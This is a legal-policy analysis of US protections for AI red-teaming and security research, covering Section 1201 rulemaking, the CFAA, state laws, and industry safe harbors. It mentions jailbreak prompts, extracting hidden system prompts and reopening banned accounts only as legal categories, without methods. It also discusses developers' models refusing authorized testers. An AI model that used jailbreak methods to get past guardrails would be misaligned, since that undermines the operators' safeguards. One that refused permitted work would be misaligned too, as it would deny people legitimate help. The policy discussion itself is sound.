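She also doubted that the researchers were circumventing anything. Under the statute, a measure controls access to a work if it ordinarily "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment" to gain access. Perlmutter compared this definition with the techniques in the record:

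- **Opening new accounts after a ban.** A login system is a genuine access control, but most district courts that have considered the question have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even without authorization. Breaking into the login system would be a different matter.
- **Working around rate limits.** A rate limit requires users to hold back and does not ask them to supply anything in order to get in. She therefore concluded that it was not an access control of the kind the section covers.
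- **Jailbreak prompts and fine-tuning** (further training of a model on the user's own data). Guardrails do not lock users out of a system, since a nearly infinite variety of prompts will pass through them. She added that, on the evidence before her, the system does not process a jailbreak prompt differently from any other prompt.

The argument about guardrails is the weakest of these. NTIA's example was a model trained not to reveal a particular hidden text, which might itself be copyrighted. Even if most prompts pass the guardrails, someone who extracts that text may have circumvented the barrier around it. Perlmutter replied only that jailbreak prompting "as described in the record" was unlikely to count as circumvention.

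Perlmutter gave little weight to the claims about a chilling effect. The supporters had argued that the office had granted related exemptions without insisting on proof such as lawsuits or cease-and-desist letters. She agreed that such proof was not always necessary, but she found no concrete example of a project abandoned because of Section 1201. The study that left out Ernie went ahead with chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. The researcher whom Midjourney banned opened more accounts and finished his project.

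This standard is hard for researchers to meet because a quietly dropped project leaves little evidence. But the supporters could have asked their more than 350 signatories for signed accounts of abandoned work, and a few of these would have answered the objection directly. Perlmutter also worried that an unnecessary exemption could do harm by implying that researchers outside its terms were breaking the law.

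NTIA had asked the Register, if she refused the new exemption, to read the existing security exemption as covering at least some trustworthiness research. She declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption and partly because it has the same conditions about lawful acquisition and authorization. She also objected to NTIA's plan to remove those conditions from a new exemption, which she called "a dramatic expansion" with possible costs for the companies whose servers the researchers used. The supporters were therefore left with a draft that would not have covered most of their research and a version that the Register thought went too far.

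Suzy Wilson, the office's general counsel, told reporters that the refusal was not a judgment on the value of the research. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* (2024) quotes her saying that NTIA tends to look at policy, whereas the office has to consider what Section 1201 allows. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* reports her suggestion that other agencies or Congress might want to act.

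### Ellis's reading of the decision

Ellis, by then an adviser to Bugcrowd, commented on the outcome in December 2024. Alger (2024), in *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*, quotes him as saying that good-faith security and safety researchers could use the techniques the Register had discussed "without fear of reprisal under DMCA". He acknowledged that the office had not granted an exemption, but said it had explicitly described such research as "not violating DMCA".

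Ellis was right about his main point, that the refusal to grant the exemption gave researchers something useful. He limited this claim to the techniques in the recommendation and to Section 1201. He did not suggest that companies would stop closing accounts or that the CFAA no longer mattered.

"Without fear" was still too strong. Perlmutter wrote that the techniques were "unlikely" to fall under Section 1201 and limited her findings to the record before her. A company could still sue a researcher, and a judge would then decide what the statute means. The researcher could cite her analysis, which would probably help a good deal, but an exemption would have been a much stronger defense. If the case involved jailbreak prompts that reveal a system prompt, the researcher would also have to explain why NTIA had reached the opposite conclusion.

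The Hacking Policy Council, which had asked for the clarification, was more careful. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's account, Geiger and Tanvi Chopra welcomed the clarification but stressed that "this is not an exemption". They said that researchers who use only these techniques "may not be liable" and "may have legal grounds" to resist a threat, but warned that Section 1201 probably still prohibits breaking encryption for AI research whose purpose isn't security.

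Ellis's wording obscures that last problem. He mentioned safety researchers but described the result as one for "good-faith security research" on large language models. Security research already had an exemption, and the petition was about faults that might fall outside it. The difference hardly matters for the techniques Perlmutter discussed, because her reasoning does not depend on why someone writes a prompt or opens an account.

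The purpose of the research matters when a researcher has to break an actual digital lock. Suppose two people buy the same device and each decrypts its software to examine the AI model inside. The security exemption can protect the one looking for a way that attackers could take over the device. The one studying whether the model treats people differently by race probably has no exemption, even though both broke the same lock in the same way.

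Ellis also said that people had often used the DMCA in the past to retaliate against security researchers, and that this discouraged research. In the Class 4 proceeding, Perlmutter found no sign that the companies running AI platforms had used Section 1201 to deter the AI research at issue.

### The next rulemaking

The U.S. Copyright Office's tenth triennial rulemaking is now under way. The Office called for petitions in June 2026 and published its proposals on October 28. According to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which opponents have contested and will go through the full process. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists the exemption for good-faith security research among those up for renewal, so it should continue until October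 2030.

AI trustworthiness research has no exemption to renew, so its supporters would need a new petition and new evidence. The office has sorted the contested renewal and the petitions for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Its summary names only the class on repair and does not show whether anyone has proposed AI research again. Supporters of the ten classes have until December 7, 2026 to submit their first evidence. Opponents must respond by February 22, 2027, and final replies are due on March 22.

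## Bugcrowd, the Hacking Policy Council and the gaps left for AI testing

The 2022 charging policy left state prosecutors free to charge security researchers, and neither that policy nor the copyright exemption clearly covers people who test AI systems for bias. The Hacking Policy Council, which Bugcrowd helped found, published positions on both problems in 2023. Three years later, researchers still have little legal protection in either area, and most of the council's recent work is on other subjects.

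### The council and Ellis's place in it

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington think tank set up by the law firm Venable, launched the Hacking Policy Council on April 13, 2023. The founding members were Bugcrowd, its competitors HackerOne and Intigriti, the consultancy Luta Security, Google and Intel. Ellis joined the advisory committee, along with Amit Elazari, then at Intel, and Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer. "There are advocacy groups for reptile owners but not hackers," Cohen said in CyberScoop's *New hacker advocacy group seeks to protect work of security researchers*.

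The Hacking Policy Council set out to improve the legal environment for security research and bug bounties, strengthen ties between researchers, businesses and policymakers, prevent new legal restrictions on research, and expand the use of vulnerability disclosure policies. It now also wants the law to protect AI red teaming, which means probing an AI system as an adversary would.

Ellis said in TechTarget's *Hacking Policy Council launches, aims to improve bug disclosure* that he hoped the chilling effect on good-faith research would go away, so that "benevolent hackers can operate freely and without fear". Bugcrowd's chief executive, Dave Gerry, separately worried that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and a proposed US rule on incident reporting could force companies to reveal flaws they had not yet fixed. Google gave a similar reason for joining. So from the start, the council represented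 companies that receive vulnerability reports as well as the people who send them.

The Hacking Policy Council mainly files comments on proposed rules. It also publishes position statements, signs joint letters and meets officials. Its first listed filing, to the US standards agency NIST, dates from almost four weeks before the council's launch. At a hacker conference in August 2023, it ran a workshop on how to send feedback to policymakers.

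The council makes these filings in its own name, not Ellis's, and on behalf of members with differing interests. One member, Google, builds AI models that independent researchers want to test. Ellis's seat on the advisory committee doesn't show that he wrote or agreed with any particular sentence in the filings. The council still lists him there under Bugcrowd's name, although he no longer has an operational role at the company.

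### Charging policies for state prosecutors

On August 8, 2023, the council published a position statement on how state prosecutors should treat security researchers. Harley Geiger, then the council's coordinator, explained on ITSPmagazine's podcast *Security, Laws, and Vulnerabilities* that changing federal law does not change state computer crime laws unless Congress specifies that it does, and that many state laws are broader than the CFAA. He said that some of Missouri's offences lack the CFAA's intent requirement, and that merely trying to find a password without authorization is technically an offence in Maryland. Researchers often look for passwords that manufacturers have built into devices, and Geiger thought the Maryland law could apply to people who do this to devices they own.

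Geiger hoped that states would adopt charging policies like the Justice Department's. A prosecutor's office can adopt one without new legislation, but the policy would protect researchers only from the prosecutors it binds. In the Missouri case over teachers' Social Security numbers, a county prosecutor decided whether to bring charges, so a policy for the state attorney general's staff might not have applied.

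The clearest result so far is a webinar for state officials. Ellis wrote, in a post that Bugcrowd published under his name on January 15, 2025, that the council had cohosted it with the National Association of Attorneys General to teach officials to distinguish malicious hacking from good-faith research. He called this work one of the year's most "personal and impactful" initiatives but named no state that had adopted a policy.

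Reason Foundation's *Let the good hackers help*, a commentary from early 2026, gives examples of state laws that remain broad. California punishes access to a computer "without permission", and Texas requires the owner's "effective consent". Florida police arrested a security professional in 2016 after he broke into election websites and publicized their weaknesses. Even a good charging policy might not have protected him. He had used credentials he obtained through a flaw, and prosecutors could have argued that this was more than he needed to do to prove his point.

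Washington State has gone further than the council asked. Its computer crime law excludes "white hat security research" and violations of a website's terms of service from access without authorization. Because this protection is in statute, prosecutors cannot withdraw it as they could a charging policy.

Researchers still fear these laws despite the federal reforms. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports that anti-hacking laws such as the CFAA and its British counterpart have pushed researchers to abandon work, leave flaws unreported or quit the field.

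### Recommendations on AI red teaming

The council's second position, published on December 12, 2023, called for legal clarity and liability protection for AI red teaming. President Biden had recently signed an executive order that used the term much more broadly than security professionals do. In security, a red team imitates an attacker, but the order also counted structured testing for "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as red teaming.

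In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *AI Hacking in the White House’s Executive Order*, Geiger and his colleague Tanvi Chopra welcomed the wider definition but objected that the order ignored independent researchers. They asked agencies to say whether existing protections for security research covered attempts to bypass a model's guardrails, and to extend the protections if they did not. The same gap affects organizations that want to warn each other. A 2015 law protects companies that share details of cybersecurity threats, but it might not protect a bank that told other banks its chatbot treated customers differently by race.

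The council pursued the copyright part of this agenda through the rulemaking that ended in the October 2024 refusal, while HackerOne pursued the CFAA part in its own name. In April 2024, Cohen (2024) asked the Justice Department to protect AI trustworthiness research as it did security research. That October, HackerOne (2024) praised the department for supporting the idea, and Geiger and Chopra wrote that officials were exploring CFAA protections for people who report AI flaws. But Johnson (2026) reported in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that no further guidance had appeared by January 2026.

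In his January 2025 post for Bugcrowd, Ellis wrote that by "securing these exemptions" for AI research, the council had let researchers test AI systems without fear of breaking the law. This was wrong. The Librarian of Congress had refused the exemption three months earlier, as Ellis himself had acknowledged in his comments the month before the post. He may have been using "exemptions" loosely to mean the Register's helpful analysis, but a researcher who relied on the post would have wrongly believed they had a legal defense.

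In another post on Bugcrowd's site, the writer calls for a safe harbor designed for AI, with clear rules for testers, protection from liability and a standard form for reporting flaws. The post has no byline, but the writer speaks as a co-founder of disclose.io, so it is probably by Ellis. The writer also urges AI companies to pay for reports of safety and trustworthiness flaws as well as security flaws, and suggests that platforms like Bugcrowd could handle the reports. This would bring Bugcrowd business, but it would also help researchers by giving them somewhere to report bias.

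### The council's priorities in 2025 and 2026

The council's work list has 17 entries for 2025 and 2026. Seven concern the Pall Mall Process, an international effort to curb the irresponsible use of commercial hacking tools. Two are about the Cyber Resilience Act, and others deal with water systems in New York, critical infrastructure in New Zealand and a cybersecurity law in Latvia.

None of the 17 titles mentions the CFAA, Section 1201 or state charging policies, though the filings themselves might. The council's March 2025 comments on the federal AI Action Plan, for example, could have discussed protections for researchers. The list includes no filing in the current copyright rulemaking, although the council filed twice in the previous round. The council seems to have shifted its focus toward regulation of companies and of the market for hacking tools, in line with the concerns Gerry and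 Google expressed at the launch.

The Hacking Policy Council still gives the subject some attention. In a more recent statement, *Securing Super Intelligence Requires Protecting Good-Faith Security Research*, the Council urged a new task force to make sure its recommendations protect legitimate security research.

### A banned account and a new one

Suppose a researcher opens an account with a commercial chatbot and asks it to rank thousands of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The company closes the account because its terms forbid attempts to produce discriminatory answers. The researcher registers again with another email address and finishes the study.

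The researcher agreed to the company's terms and broke them, so the company can close the second account too. None of the federal reforms prevents this. The company could also sue for breach of contract, though it might struggle to show that a bias study cost it much.

The Register's 2024 analysis of Section 1201 favors the researcher. Geiger and Chopra, in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, list opening a new account after a ban among the techniques the office cleared. A court could disagree, but this part of the law is fairly clear.

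The CFAA is the least settled part. Before the ban, the researcher had permission to use the chatbot, and under *Van Buren* a bad purpose alone does not make permitted access a crime. After the ban, the researcher can argue that access was still open because the company lets anyone register and the new password worked. The company can answer that it had shut out this particular person and that the new account hid who was behind it. The Supreme Court left open whether written limits can make access unauthorized, and the Register's analysis does not help because it concerns a different statute. If the company spent $5,000 investigating the accounts, it could try to bring a civil suit.

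Under the federal charging policy, breaking the terms would not by itself justify a charge. A clear cease-and-desist letter would end the researcher's permission, but an automated suspension notice may not. The researcher also can't count on the good-faith clause, which fits measuring bias much less well than looking for a way to read other customers' conversations.

A federal prosecution still seems very unlikely. CCIPS, the Justice Department section that prosecutors must consult first, supported the copyright exemption for AI research. But that support gives the researcher no defense under the CFAA and doesn't bind state prosecutors. A ban looks worse for the researcher under California's "without permission" wording than under the federal policy.

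### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

The chatbot's owner could remove most of this uncertainty by giving permission. In January 2026, HackerOne published standard wording for such permission, called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. It extends the company's 2022 terms for ordinary software to AI testing, including research on safety and unintended behavior. Cohen told Johnson that the Justice Department's policy had helped security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

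Companies that adopt the framework promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research and to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorized work. They also grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, according to SecurityBrief Asia. HackerOne says the framework defines good-faith AI research and clearly authorizes responsible testing. In the chatbot example, that authorization would resolve the hardest CFAA question if the study met the definition.

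The framework is voluntary, however, and covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a shop adopted it for a customer service chatbot built on another company's model, the shop's promise would not bind the model's developer, who could still object to the tests or cut off access. The shop would have to support the researcher if the developer brought a claim, but it could not force the developer to drop it.

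Johnson does not report that OpenAI or Anthropic had adopted the framework, and neither company responded to his questions. He describes both as controlling outside research more tightly. OpenAI selects testers for its own network and commissions their work. Anthropic's disclosure policy defines good faith as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. Like the federal definition, Anthropic's may not cover tests for bias.

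### Disclose.io on the state AI bills

Disclose.io raised a different concern in August 2026, about people who use AI to test other systems. Its post *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examines ten bills in seven states, counting companion bills once. Four are now law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills require large AI developers to take steps such as publishing safety plans, reducing catastrophic risks and reporting incidents. They create no offence for researchers, but they also have no safe harbor for authorized security research that uses an advanced AI model.

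Ellis co-founded disclose.io, but the post carries only the project's name, so its argument cannot be attributed to him. His own recent posts on AI and security address other questions. In *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (2026), he argues that attackers can adopt AI faster than defenders. *Dichotomies* (2026), his October post on disputes about AI and security, does not discuss safe harbors.

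Disclose.io begins its argument with a tester whom a client has hired to attack its network. The tester asks an AI model to help interpret a scan, and the request looks much like one from a criminal. A law that requires the model's developer to plan for cyberattacks gives the developer one more reason to have the model refuse, and most of the bills give it no reason to check whether the client agreed to the test. A Michigan bill, for example, would require developers to plan for an attack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" but does not mention authorization.

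Disclose.io accepts that the bills, read literally, concern only disasters. Michigan's threshold is more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and no ordinary security test comes close. But Disclose.io argues that developers will restrict any capability that could in theory contribute to such a disaster, and so will affect work far below the threshold.

That is plausible, but disclose.io labels the risk an inference, not something the bills require. It also notes that AI companies refused requests for help with hacking before anyone drafted these bills. A refusal today is therefore weak evidence of the new laws' effect. Evidence that refusals of authorized testers rose after a law took effect would make the case much stronger.

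The drafting still matters because California's law and several others cover cyberattacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A test that a person directs step by step falls outside that wording, but an AI agent that scans a client's network on its own might be covered. Connecticut avoids the problem by defining a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that impairs data or a system. Under that definition, an authorized test is not a cyberattack, even if an AI runs it alone.

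Disclose.io recommends Connecticut's definition to other states but notes that it is not a safe harbor. The definition excludes authorized tests from the risks a developer must plan for, but the developer may still refuse to help with them. A safe harbor would forbid the developer from treating such a test as misuse. That would be difficult to write, because a prompt doesn't show whether a tester has a signed contract, and a criminal can claim to have one. The law would have to specify what proof of permission a developer must accept.
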